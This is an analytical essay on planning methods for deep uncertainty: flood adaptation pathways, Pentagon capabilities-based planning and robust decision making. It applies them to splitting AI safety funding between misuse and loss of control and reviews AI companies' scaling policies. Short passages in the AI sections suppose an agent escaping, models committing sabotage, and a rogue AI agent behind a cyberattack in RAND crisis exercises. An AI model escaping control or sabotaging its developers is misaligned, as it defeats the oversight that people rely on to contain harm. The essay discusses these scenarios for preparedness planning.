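In July 2025, the state cancelled the largest restoration project, the Mid-Barataria sediment diversion. The project would have let part of the Mississippi flow through an opening in its levee, carrying sediment into a basin where the marsh is disappearing. Its designers expected it to build or sustain more than 50 square kilometres of land over 50 years, at a cost of about $3 billion, paid mostly from settlements over the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Construction began in August 2023, and the state had spent more than $500 million by the time it cancelled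 the project.

Governor Jeff Landry's administration objected to the cost and to the harm that fresh water would do to oysters, shrimp and the people who fish for them. Supporters of the diversion replied that the marsh, and eventually the fisheries, would disappear without new sediment. The state has proposed a smaller diversion nearby instead.

An adaptive plan should allow people to drop a bad project, but no signpost had shown that the diversion would build less land than expected. The cancellation followed a change of government. The planners had tested their projects against a wide range of sea levels and storms, but their 2023 modelling assumed that the state would finish Mid-Barataria. The opposition of fishing communities was well known, and the planners could have tested a future in which those communities won.

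### How far these cases are typical

Haasnoot and colleagues looked at how widely planners have used adaptive pathways. They selected 238 papers for close study from 1,442 that cite one of three founding works. Of the 238, 167 contained a case study, and in 68 of those the researchers had involved the people affected. The reviewers caution that such involvement does not mean anyone adopted a plan. They also cite an assessment of 61 coastal regions that found something like pathways planning in only eight.

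Monitoring is rare too, although an adaptive plan depends on it. Eighteen papers in the review identified indicators to watch, and 13 gave values that would trigger action, usually for use in a computer model. *Adaptation pathways to inform policy and practice in the context of development* (Sparkes, Totin and colleagues, 2023) found even less monitoring in a journal issue with twelve contributions on pathways. Only one empirical paper made monitoring and evaluation part of its research, and none of the twelve was mainly about the performance thresholds that a Thames-style plan relies on. Some of the twelve reviewed existing literature or cases and may not have needed monitoring.

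The 2024 review found limited evidence of implementation, and its authors write that few pathways anywhere have been "fully implemented". They give three reasons:

- most planning rules expect a fixed plan, so a flexible one is hard to fit in
- officials are reluctant to leave developers uncertain about what they will be able to build
- developers want quick profits, and the politicians who approve their projects have short terms

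The law can make adaptive planning harder. In the United States, agencies may write adaptive plans for managing water, but courts have rejected some for not specifying how the agency would meet its legal duties. A plan to decide later, when more is known, is difficult to enforce.

Haasnoot and colleagues still value the approach because they think it gives decision-makers confidence to act despite uncertainty, reveals options they had overlooked and draws attention to choices that would be hard to reverse. On the Eyre Peninsula in South Australia, people were relieved to learn that they did not have to do everything at once. But in another project, planners learned how uncertain sea level rise was and used that uncertainty to justify a fixed solution, partly because they doubted they could enforce a flexible one.

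The review also identifies weaknesses. Analyses become unwieldy as planners add more hazards, goals and groups of people. Most pathways consist of small adjustments, even where a community may eventually have to move. Analysts often plan as if one benevolent authority made all the decisions, an assumption that fits Hawke's Bay and the Colorado poorly.

Two of the four reviewers, Haasnoot and Kwakkel, helped invent the method. The team relied mostly on its own experience and on planning documents to judge whether pathways had contributed to decisions. The favourable findings are therefore weaker evidence than the unfavourable ones, since people rarely exaggerate the failures of their own ideas.

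### Why nobody can yet compare outcomes

The individual cases come out as follows on the tests of use, influence and implementation:

| Case | Use | Influence | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thames Estuary | Yes | Probably, on the timing of decisions | Under way, but later steps lack funding |
| Delta Programme | Yes | On people's thinking; less clear on decisions | Under way |
| Hutt River | Yes | Yes, though residents chose the less flexible option | Under way |
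| Hawke's Bay | Yes | Yes, on the panels' recommendations | Delayed by disputes over money and leadership |
| Colorado River | Yes | Little on the choice of a plan | Too little to prevent the 2022 crisis |
| Louisiana | Yes | Yes, on the choice of projects | Many projects built, the largest restoration project cancelled |

Hardly any research compares the results of these methods with those of conventional planning. Even the 2024 review covered where people used pathways, how they designed them and what the pathways contributed to decisions, but did not examine outcomes such as whether fewer homes flooded.

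One obstacle is that the disasters are rare. Suppose a city's defences have a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing in any year. The chance that they hold for 40 years is 0.999⁴⁰, or about 96%. If bad planning made failure five times as likely, the chance would still be 0.995⁴⁰, or about 82%. Over a 40-year career, most badly planned cities would look as safe as well-planned ones.

Even comparing many places may not show whether pathways reduce flooding. If 100 towns plan conventionally and each has a 1-in-200 chance of flooding each year, they can expect about ten floods over 20 years. Another 100 towns that use pathways and have half that chance can expect about five. A difference of that size could easily be due to luck, even though the method has halved the risk. Floods also hit neighbouring towns together, which makes the comparison even less reliable.

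The towns would also differ in other ways. Haasnoot and colleagues observe that the most thorough applications come from places with money and long-running programmes, such as London, New York and the Netherlands. These places would probably manage floods better than average with any method. We also can't observe what London would have built without the Thames plan.

Researchers could get some evidence sooner by giving two teams the information that planners had in 1980, having one plan with pathways and the other conventionally, and simulating both plans with the weather that followed. They could also compare how much money different authorities spent on works that turned out to be unnecessary. These studies would test the claim that flexibility avoids waste, but they wouldn't settle whether adaptive plans save lives.

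### The conditions that helped

The successes depended on favourable conditions. The sea rises slowly and tide gauges measure it every day, so the Environment Agency could see a problem with closures more than a decade ahead and had time to move its deadlines. The models also rest on well-tested physics. Engineers can check a simulation of tides or river flow against long records, so people on opposing sides of a dispute may accept its results.

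London was also lucky in other ways. Its barrier's designers had built in a large safety margin, which gave later planners time to learn. One danger, high water, dominated the analysis. London also has so much to protect that even minimal spending on the defences would return about £88 in benefits for every £1. In a poorer place with weaker defences, waiting for better information might leave people exposed, and the first steps might be less obvious.

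The Colorado shows that good signals and models are not enough by themselves. It has excellent records and a shared simulation of the whole river, but no single authority that all seven states will accept when water has to be cut. The Delta Programme has an advantage because the Dutch settled who would be responsible and where the money would come from before they faced the hardest choices. Haasnoot and colleagues also recommend clear accountability, long-term funding, regular evaluation, and leaders who support the approach.

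Even an authority with money can lose political support. Louisiana had a single agency, a plan that lawmakers had approved unanimously, and billions of dollars reserved for restoration. These kept the plan in place through several elections but did not protect its most contested project from a governor who opposed it.

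## The record in defence planning

Military planners, unlike flood planners, face opponents who study their defences and look for gaps. So do people trying to prevent the misuse of AI. Paul Davis, a former Pentagon official who joined RAND in 1981, developed much of its work on planning for uncertain wars. In *Rethinking Defense Planning*, Davis (2007) warns that if the United States merely maintains the forces it has, its adversaries will find ways to defeat them. Yet the US National Academies, writing about nuclear security, point out that intelligence assessments do not cover how adversaries would respond to American plans.

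Governments divide defence budgets in much the way that funders divide AI safety budgets. Smaller conflicts are likely, while a war between great powers is unlikely but could be catastrophic. A new aircraft can take 20 years to develop, so officials commit the money long before they know which war the aircraft will fight in. Their forecasts have often been poor. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Threats or Capabilities?* (2009) reports that senators discussed several threats with Dick Cheney at his confirmation hearing for defence secretary in March 1989, but nobody mentioned Iraq, which invaded Kuwait 17 months later.

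### The lesser included case

During the Cold War, the United States built its conventional forces mainly to stop a Soviet attack on Western Europe. Planners often treated smaller wars as "lesser included cases", which needed no forces of their own. They reasoned that fighting the Soviet Union would be the hardest task and that forces able to do it could also do easier ones, so the budget only had to cover the hardest.

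American preparations for a war against Soviet forces worked against Iraq in 1991. The Pentagon had started developing the F-117 stealth fighter and other new weapons in the late 1970s, and they helped win the Gulf War quickly. The Army had designed its doctrine and training for a battle against Soviet-style armies in central Europe. Iraq's army had Soviet tanks and fought in open desert, so the war was a smaller version of the one the Americans had prepared for.

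Around 2000, many planners wanted to cut the Army by another 20% because air power had done so well in the Gulf and the Balkans. The 2003 invasion of Iraq went as well as they could have hoped, but the fighting then turned into an insurgency, for which Davis judges that American forces and their doctrine were unprepared. The forces spent four years adapting and had to rush an order for heavy vehicles that could survive roadside bombs, a kind of equipment that reformers had strongly opposed a few years earlier. Part of the failure was that the military planned too little for stabilising Iraq, because policymakers insisted it would not be a problem, and this was unrelated to how planners had sized the forces.

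Forces built for small wars are not prepared for a large one either. *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that recent wars have used advanced munitions faster than the counterterrorism campaigns of the early 2000s ever required.

Preventing misuse is a different task from preventing loss of control, because a system that developers can control perfectly may still do what a criminal asks. The claim that work on loss of control also covers misuse is a lesser-included-case argument. It assumes that a method that could control a superhuman system would also stop a criminal from misusing a chatbot. The reverse claim, that work on misuse also covers loss of control, has a similar flaw. A company can build excellent defences against outside hackers and still be unprepared for its own agent, which already has passwords and permission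 to use its computers.

The small model of the split can show how much overlap the argument needs. Let s be the effect on misuse of a dollar spent on loss of control, as a fraction of the effect of a dollar spent directly on misuse. The remaining loss is then

L(x) = M · exp(−a[x + s(1 − x)]) + C · exp(−b(1 − x))

With s = 0 this is the original model, and with s = 1 misuse is a true lesser included case. In F1, the future in which misuse is the larger risk and money reduces both, the losses are:

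| Split | s = 0 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Everything on loss of control | 10.3 | 3.9 | 1.6 |

Spending everything on loss of control does better than an 80/20 split only if s is above about 0.67. Monitoring might reach that level, but the funder in this example has already paid for monitoring and the other shared measures. The remaining work, such as alignment theory, does little against misuse, so s is probably much closer to 0.

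### From one standard war to capabilities-based planning

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the Pentagon needed a new way to decide how large its forces should be. It chose to base their size on possible wars against regional powers such as Iraq and North Korea, but still tended to plan for one detailed version of each war. Analysts at RAND thought this hid the most important risks. In the mid-1990s they began showing senior officials a chart with days of warning before a war on one axis and the enemy's strength on the other. The standard planning scenario was a single dot in the area where American forces would probably win, but the same forces would probably fail if the enemy gave little warning.

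Planners could also use the chart to value new forces. A fairly small force with precision weapons that could arrive within days would make success possible in many more versions of the war, if other circumstances, such as help from allies, were favourable. Planners who looked only at the dot would have seen little benefit. In a 2012 review for RAND, Davis argues that planners should value an option by how well it deals with uncertainty rather than by its marginal improvement to the standard case.

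*Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (Davis, 2002) explains how to turn this idea into requirements. Planners begin with a broad list of possible wars, then pick out a few difficult tasks that recur in them. One is stopping an invading army within 100 kilometres. An army that meets little resistance can advance 40 to 100 kilometres a day, so the defenders have between one day and two and a half. Their command systems, surveillance and weapons therefore have to work almost from the first day, whichever country is invading. Planners can then compare ways of meeting that requirement.

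Davis defined capabilities-based planning as planning under uncertainty to provide capabilities that suit a wide range of challenges, within a budget that forces choices. It was already official policy by then. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had announced a "capabilities-based" approach in the Quadrennial Defense Review of September 2001, which would focus more on how an adversary might fight than on who it might be. The U.S. Air Force's *Capability Based Planning* (2006), an internal instruction, repeated much of Davis's definition almost word for word.

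The approach began to lose favour while American troops were still in Iraq. Robert Gates, Rumsfeld's successor, wanted to prepare for what he called "real threats, posed by real-world adversaries", and the review that began in 2009 relied heavily on scenarios about particular countries. In January 2018, Defense Secretary Jim Mattis published a National Defense Strategy that centred official policy on named threats, ranking competition with China and Russia above terrorism as the Pentagon's main concern. As a general in 2009, Mattis had suggested that moving away from specific threats might have reduced public support for the armed forces.

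Planners can return to naming countries without planning for a single war. Davis's illustrative list of 2002 already included a Chinese attack on Taiwan and a Russian threat to the Baltic states. He called the contrast between capabilities and threats a "red herring". He thought the mistake was to prepare for one version of each war, with fixed assumptions about warning, allies and tactics. The 2018 strategy avoids that mistake only if planners test many versions of a war with China.

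### The critics' case and Davis's replies

Critics objected that if planners do not say whom they expect to fight, they can justify almost any weapon. In 2015, USNI News, the US Naval Institute's news site, published the example of a short-range stealth fighter. It would have been very useful in Europe in 1990, where NATO had many well-protected airfields. It would be much less useful against China, because Pacific distances are great and Chinese missiles could destroy the few bases within reach. A planner who imagines a generic enemy with good air defences would not notice the difference. The article quotes Sharon Burke, a former assistant secretary of defence, who thought the approach meant that officials did not know who the enemy was but "wanted really big weapons programs, anyway".

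Others complained that it blurred priorities. Ralph Peters, a columnist and retired officer, compared it to buying flood insurance while your house is on fire. He and other supporters of the ground forces thought the Pentagon was neglecting soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan to buy advanced aircraft for wars that might never happen.

Davis replies that his definition requires choices within a budget, so anyone who uses uncertainty to justify asking for everything is not following the method. He also argues that, whatever its faults, capabilities-based planning encourages "prudent worrying" about needs beyond the obvious threats. But he concedes in his review for RAND that the Pentagon's early efforts rejected discussion of specific adversaries and often never made choices. Without pressure on the budget, he adds, the method can become an exercise in finding shortfalls and "seeking blank checks".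 American defence spending rose quickly after 2001, so officials could postpone many hard choices. AI safety funders whose budgets double every year could do the same.

The reply about fixed budgets also leaves open what officials should prefer. To address this, Davis recommends scoring each option against several objectives and showing how the ranking changes with officials' views. In one illustration, the most expensive option is worth buying under one set of views but is no better than a cheaper option under another. This method makes the disagreement easier to see, but officials still have to settle it.

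Events don't strongly support either capabilities-based or threat-based planning. USNI News lists adversaries that capabilities-based planning failed to deter, including al-Qaeda, Russia in Ukraine and China in the South China Sea, but gives no reason to think that threat-based planning would have deterred them. Air & Space Forces Magazine defends capabilities-based planning with a list of surprises that it attributes to threat-based planning, but two of them, the Iraqi insurgency and the revival of the Taliban, came after Rumsfeld had switched to capabilities-based planning.

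A broad list of futures can also leave out the one that matters. Davis was an expert deliberately trying to think broadly when he wrote his 2002 list, though he offered it only as an illustration. The list included an American invasion to change a hostile country's government, but none of his priority tasks was to govern and police the country afterwards, as the occupation of Iraq later required.

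### Searching a plan for weak assumptions

Assumption-based planning might have caught that omission. According to RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, researchers there developed it mainly to help the US Army with medium- and long-term plans. It needs no computer model. Determined critics take an existing plan and:

1. list the assumptions it depends on, including those that nobody has written down
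2. identify which of these could fail within the plan's lifetime and ruin it
3. choose signposts that would show an assumption starting to fail
4. propose "shaping" actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold
5. propose "hedging" actions, which prepare for its failure

A funder could use the method on an 80/20 split like this:

| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
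|---|---|---|---|
| Developers quickly notice when their own agents cause harm | A victim discovers an incident before the developer does | Improve monitoring inside companies | Prepare ways to isolate affected systems |
| Filters on commercial models keep dangerous help from most criminals | A model that anyone can download gives the same help | Persuade developers to test models before publishing them | Expand DNA screening |

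The first assumption has already failed at least once, in the Hugging Face incident.

Planners cannot list every assumption, so Davis and other RAND researchers also recommend general hedges, such as reserve forces and vigorous research. Each surprise on a planner's list may be unlikely, but the chance that at least one will happen is much higher. For example, if 20 independent surprises each have a 5% chance of happening in the next decade, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

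Davis describes assumption-based planning as well developed and often used, and it takes little effort to try. But it works only if leaders allow people to question the plan. Before the Iraq war, the policymakers in charge assumed that stabilisation would be easy, which was the assumption that most needed questioning. Davis says that during the 1999 Kosovo war the American military believed it was not allowed to plan in detail for a ground invasion in case bombing failed.

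### The munitions-mix study

An air force has to decide how many weapons of each type to stockpile. Long-range missiles let aircraft stay away from air defences but are expensive, while cheap bombs are plentiful but require aircraft to fly closer. The best mix depends on which wars the country fights, in what order and how soon after one another.

Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, applied robust decision making to this problem. They compared plans that combined a desired mix of air-launched weapons with rules for replacing the weapons used in each campaign. They put a fast computer model that assigned weapons to targets inside a "scenario generator", which produced many thousands of plausible 20-year series of military campaigns. They then tested the plans against these series under varying threats and funding. In a conventional analysis,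 they would more likely have looked for the best stockpile for one or two standard wars.

One plan proved robust over a wide range of futures. Its success depended on the restocking rules as well as the weapons, which is the study's most interesting result. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a first war uses 600 missiles, and a second war two years later needs 800:

| Plan | Stock at the start | Left after the first war | Built in two years | Available for the second war |
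|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large stock, slow restocking | 1,200 | 600 | 100 | 700 |
| Smaller stock, fast restocking | 1,000 | 400 | 500 | 900 |

The larger stockpile runs out in the second war, and the smaller one does not. But if the first war needed 1,100 missiles, only the larger stockpile would be enough. A planner who tested only single wars would never find the shortage in the second war.

AI safety funders could have the same problem with staff. An institute that sends all its evaluators to deal with a cyberattack may have none left when an agent escapes a month later. How quickly it can hire and train replacements may matter as much as how many evaluators it had at the start.

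Lempert and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept and discuss the difficulties of fitting the method into the Pentagon's existing procedures. The study therefore shows that analysts can use robust decision making on a realistic defence problem, but it does not show that the Pentagon bought different weapons as a result. Its result also depends on which campaigns the generator can produce. An enemy who learned what was in the stockpile might choose a kind of war that the stockpile was badly suited to, and a plan is robust against such an enemy only if the simulated campaigns include that kind of war.

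RAND had made an earlier attempt in 1997, when its researchers published an exploratory study of weapon mixes that varied how reliable the weapons were, how often aircraft could fly and when forces arrived. In 2016 its researchers were still demonstrating that such an analysis was possible.

Leftwich, Knopman and colleagues (2019), in *Air Force Capability Development Planning*, advised a new Air Force office on how to choose investments when nobody could assign probabilities to future threats. They recommended robust decision making, but Air Force participants in a workshop doubted that they had suitable models or enough trained staff. RAND therefore suggested starting with one timely investment decision and a mostly qualitative analysis, which the office could finish within 8 to 12 months. RAND also warned that the method would produce a comparison of trade-offs instead of a single answer.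 This advice suggests that the method was still far from routine use three years after the munitions study.

### Why the Pentagon returned to a few approved scenarios

*Capabilities for Joint Analysis in the Department of Defense* (Davis, 2016), written at the request of Congress, examined how the Pentagon analysed its future needs. Under the process used until 2011, the policy office wrote scenarios based on the defence strategy. The Joint Staff, which works for the country's most senior military officer, decided how American forces would fight in each one. The Pentagon's cost assessment office then added data and results from large models of whole campaigns. The resulting "analytic baseline" gave everyone the same starting point, which made rival studies easier to compare.

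Officials intended analysts to vary the assumptions in each baseline, but analysts rarely did, because each variation required a new concept of how to fight and new data, all of which the offices had to coordinate. The policy office's scenarios described many uncertainties, while the baseline followed one narrow path through them. Davis concludes that the process "buried uncertainty and disagreement", even though the people involved were skilled and cooperative. During the same decade, successive defence secretaries were calling for flexible forces.

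In 2011 the head of the cost assessment office disbanded its campaign-modelling team. Critics had found the process slow, opaque and of little help with the hardest decisions. For the budget reviews of fiscal years 2012 and 2014, the office started instead from extended versions of the plans that regional commanders had prepared. All the armed services objected, because they relied on the shared baselines for their own studies. Like those baselines, the commanders' plans rested on a narrow set of assumptions, and some senior officials thought they were too closely tied to the present.

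Davis's 2012 review for RAND identifies several habits behind this:

- The Pentagon tries to reach consensus, but the people who represent each office have the job of protecting its programmes.
- Established teams of analysts may be attached to big, complicated models and to scenarios that a committee has approved.
- Successful leaders like to put first things first, which makes it hard to keep paying for several objectives and for hedges.

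People may also have good reasons to hide their flexibility. Davis wrote in 2007 that budget cutters in the Pentagon and Congress punish managers who admit to having reserve funds. An AI institute that followed an adaptive pathway would face the same problem if the finance ministry treated an uncommitted reserve as money the institute did not need.

Mazarr, Best and colleagues (2019), in *The U.S. Department of Defense's Planning Process*, are less critical. They conclude that the process is not "broken", since it lets leaders test proposed forces against detailed contingencies and has begun to use faster war games. But they too find that it narrows to single "approved solutions" and adapts slowly, as it did to changing conditions in Europe, which could have large consequences for the Army. They suggest a small team that constantly invents rough scenarios and passes the most important ones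 on for full analysis.

Davis proposes a compromise between one standard case and thousands of futures. Analysts explore widely with simple models, then choose a "spanning set", a few test cases varied enough that forces able to handle all of them could probably handle whatever happens. In a 2008 study of long-range strikes, he and his colleagues chose three cases: a target requiring a very fast response, a mobile target that was hard to find, and a deeply buried target. Officials can remember three cases, and a committee can approve them. The risk is that the spanning set becomes the next approved list and nobody repeats the exploration that produced it.

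### Did the methods change any budgets?

In his 2012 review, Davis writes that the Pentagon's version of capabilities-based planning had "major effects", but he does not link them to a change in any particular weapon's budget. He also cites Gates's decision to rebalance defence spending as a sign that leaders had accepted portfolio analysis, the part of the method that weighs several objectives at once. Gates planned to add about 20,000 soldiers, while the Air Force shifted from fighters towards drones and other aircraft for smaller wars. But Air & Space Forces Magazine describes the same changes as an abandonment of capabilities-based planning. A decision that can be read as either accepting or abandoning a method is poor evidence of the method's influence. The two wars under way at the time are a simpler explanation for the changes.

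RAND's research did affect the supply of spare parts and equipment. Davis credits it with major improvements in Army and Air Force logistics, which helped supply troops in Iraq and Afghanistan. Some of the early work concerned deep uncertainty about future wars, but he attributes the more recent successes mostly to large amounts of current data. An army that orders thousands of parts a week can quickly find out whether a new method works, unlike a planner preparing for a war with China.

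On the same four tests as the climate cases, the record is weak beyond the first:

| Method | Use | Influence | Implementation | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities-based planning | Official policy from 2001 | Clear on procedures, disputed on budgets | Uneven, with hard choices often postponed | Unknown; forces were unprepared for the Iraqi insurgency |
| Assumption-based planning | Frequent, especially for the Army | Plausible, but not traced to a budget | Unknown | Unknown |
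| Robust decision making for munitions | Proof of concept | None shown | None shown | None to measure |

Secrecy may hide some successes, since the Pentagon does not publish every study behind a budget. Most of this evidence comes from RAND, which developed the methods and works for the Pentagon, so it has little reason to understate the methods' influence. Outcomes are even harder to judge than in flood planning. If a feared war does not happen, the plan may have deterred the enemy, or the enemy may never have intended to attack.

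### The munitions shortages of 2025 and 2026

Munitions are a useful test because analysts had been warning about them for years. CNAS (2023), a report from the Center for a New American Security, found that the Pentagon tended to favour ships, aircraft and vehicles over missiles and did not plan its precision weapons purchases as a whole. According to CNAS (2024), the Pentagon's next budget request, for fiscal year 2025, included $1.2 billion less for the most important precision weapons than the previous year's request.

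By April 2025 the Air Force was alarmed about its supplies after more than two years of war in Ukraine and the Middle East. *Sustained Munitions Production and Lower-Cost Designs* (Tirpak, 2025) reports that General Kenneth Wilsbach called for a mix of advanced weapons for special targets and large numbers of cheap ones to last through a long war. Lempert and colleagues had studied a similar question nine years earlier. In December 2025 a surge in production was still "elusive", according to *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production* (Loidolt, 2025).

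The wars also showed how little planners can rely on a single estimate. Brookings' *Do low munitions inventories invite aggression* (2026) notes that experts' first estimates of how long wars would last and how many people would die were often wrong by 100% or more, most recently in Iran. A war that lasts twice as long as expected needs twice as many missiles if they are used at the same rate. Brookings supports larger stocks but doubts that low ones would tempt an enemy to attack, because the enemy faces the same uncertainty.

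Robust decision making might not have prevented the shortages. CSIS traces them partly to incentives that better analysis would not have changed. Ships and aircraft serve visibly for about 30 years, while missiles sit in bunkers until there is a war or they get too old to use. Officials therefore kept cutting munitions to pay for other things, although they knew that munitions were important. Emergency reserves and spare evaluators are just as easy to cut in a quiet year, so an AI safety funder would need a rule against moving their funding to more visible projects.

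## Attempts to use these methods for AI, and what does not carry over

No published study appears to have applied the full process of robust decision making, from simulated futures to a revised plan, to the split between misuse and loss of control. No one seems to have published adaptive pathways for that split either. Researchers have tried or proposed parts of these methods for AI, and AI companies have tested triggers in practice through their safety policies.

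### Proposals and first attempts

*Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a two-article series on the Effective Altruism Forum, introduces the methods to AI governance researchers. It suggests a simulation in which companies, governments and users follow their own rules and react to one another. Analysts would test policies in tens of thousands of simulated futures, find where they fail and search for better ones. The proposal covers nearly every step of robust decision making, but the series only sketches the simulation, so there are no results.

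*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a public registry of if-then plans. An independent panel would write a library of crisis scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of essential services and government agencies would then file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts. Organisations with good plans might get easier access to government contracts, and those that failed to act when their own triggers were met could forfeit a bond.

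Like adaptive pathways, the registry would prepare actions and tie them to triggers, but it would test the plans through reviews and tabletop exercises instead of simulation. It would not help divide a budget. Mengesha acknowledges that organisations might file plans they do not intend to carry out, or lobby to narrow the list of scenarios.

A later pilot study comes closest to covering both risks with one method. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, adapted the Pentagon's capabilities-based planning to ask what a government must be able to do in an AI crisis:

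1. They collected scenarios of loss of control, AI-assisted biological attacks, AI-assisted cyberattacks and concentration of power. For each class they chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and looked for scenarios with every combination. They aimed for variety instead of likelihood.
2. They rated government capabilities, such as containing a deployed model, against each scenario. The ratings covered whether a government could improvise the capability in time, whether anything could replace it, how much it would help and what harm it might do.
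3. They ranked the capabilities under several decision rules, including a no-regret rule.

The full exercise would cover 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios, but the team had time to rate only 13 capabilities and rated each at most twice. Coordination came first under most rules, which suggests that a government could start there before agreeing on how cautious to be. The order changed under a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis. Mobilising institutions, which had ranked near the top, met that test in 4% of scenarios, while containing deployed models met it in 32%.

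The raters thought existing institutions could handle parts of a biological or cyber crisis at short notice, but were less hopeful about loss of control. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a single gap would ruin the response. If so, the small model of the split rests on a wrong assumption, that the first money does the most good. Suppose spending on loss of control achieves nothing until it reaches 30% of the budget. In F2, where loss of control is the larger risk, the 80/20 split would then lose 20.4 instead of 13.8, slightly worse than spending everything on misuse. The raters' judgments were about emergency response, and research may not work the same way.

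Mengesha and colleagues say that their method ranks priorities but does not produce an allocation or set triggers. They also concede that the choice of scenarios implicitly weights the results. American emergency planners, for example, once derived a national list of capabilities from 15 scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism.

The Federation of American Scientists took a less formal approach in January 2026, when it published "no-regrets" options based on its roundtable at the Capitol. They include government testing of advanced models, war games, channels for companies to report incidents, cooperation with allies, and a coordination centre modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center. Most of these would help with both misuse and loss of control. But the federation did not test them across a set of futures or estimate their costs, so it has not shown that they are no-regret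 measures in the strict sense. A coordination centre might take scarce experts away from testing models. The federation also recommends signposts but does not give trigger values for them.

RAND researchers have proposed plans that should hold up however AI develops. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter adversaries' AI-enabled forces. The strategy aims to avoid disaster and keep options open, without trying to win the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) or slow it down. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) compares four futures between abundance and catastrophe and argues that resilience matters more as AI incidents become more severe and spread more easily. Both papers offer candidates for a robust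 plan, but Jackson's futures are narratives, and neither paper searches for the conditions under which its plan would fail.

RAND has also run crisis exercises with human players. Rich Girven describes 52 two-hour exercises, each using one of nine scenarios. In one scenario, China announces a $200 billion project to reach AGI within a year, while an American company says it has already done so. Another, described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, involves a cyberattack that may be the work of a rogue AI agent. Many players thought that current capabilities were inadequate, and that if an agent was responsible, it might have spread too far for an effective response. They wanted to identify the attacker quickly, because the right response depended on who or what it was. Like assumption-based planning, such exercises can expose failures that a model leaves out, but they cover too few futures to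 show where a plan stops working.

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions: From Climate to AI* (2026) argues that adaptive rules should be the default for new technologies, because regulators know little at first and the technology keeps changing. It recommends periodic reviews, plus scenario planning for extreme outcomes. This supports the reasoning behind adaptive pathways, but regulators would still need to choose their own signposts and prepare actions for AI.

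Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. A regulator must fix the shares before knowing how well safety research works. Gan calculates the shares by applying minimax regret to 13 possibilities, measuring regret as the extra probability of catastrophe compared with an informed choice. In the 10 possibilities where safety research does not also make AI more capable, the regret is at most 0.28 percentage points. But Gan treats the danger as misalignment, so the model cannot be used to divide safety work between misuse and loss of control.

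| Work | Steps carried out | Main steps left out |
|---|---|---|
| *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty* | Describes the full procedure | Building and running the model |
| Mengesha's registry | Proposes scenarios, triggers and prepared actions | Simulation, comparing budgets |
| Mengesha and colleagues' pilot | Varied scenarios, ratings, several decision rules | Triggers, dividing a budget |
| Federation of American Scientists | Lists options and kinds of signpost | Testing across futures, costs, trigger values |
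| Frelinger and Mueller; Jackson | Propose robust plans | Systematic search for failures |
| Girven's exercises | Look for weaknesses in crisis responses | Wide range of futures, dividing a budget |
| *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* | Recommends reviews and scenario planning | Specific pathways and triggers |
| Gan | Simulation, minimax regret | Misuse as a separate risk, triggers |

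### Triggers in AI companies' safety policies

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of its kind. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. These policies contain if-then commitments, which require the company to have certain protections in place if a model reaches a certain level of capability. OpenAI calls its levels "High" and "Critical", and Google DeepMind calls its levels "Critical Capability Levels".

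The triggers cover both misuse and loss of control. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four, with these commitments that do not depend on competitors:

| An AI system could... | Risk | Anthropic will... |
|---|---|---|
| help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Misuse | maintain its current filters, access controls and security, or better ones |
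| help expert teams make weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes | Misuse | extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on early detection |
| commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Loss of control | report on its models' capabilities, its monitoring and the overall risk |
| compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Both | pursue stronger security, log critical AI development, assess alignment and get outside review |

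One trigger worked much as adaptive planners would hope. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter protections, known as ASL-3, for relevant models as a precaution, without being certain that the models had crossed the threshold. The policy had already led the company to develop better filters, so the prepared action was available and practical.

A more expensive trigger did not last. Earlier versions of the policy implied that Anthropic would pause development or deployment if it could not put the required protections in place. In February 2026 it removed that commitment. Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons:

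- The thresholds proved ambiguous. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that it is high. Laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.
- Governments have acted slowly, and American politics has moved towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company may be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. RAND described the strictest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

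The company also argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. An executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead" (Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong safety case or loses the lead. If all its close competitors can show that they have contained catastrophic risk, it will wait until it matches them. Neither promise covers a close race in which a competitor has weak protections.

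Critics think Anthropic broke a promise. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders conclude that AI companies' safety commitments are worthless. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their policies too. They argue that a pause would have warned the world far more effectively than a published risk report, and that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

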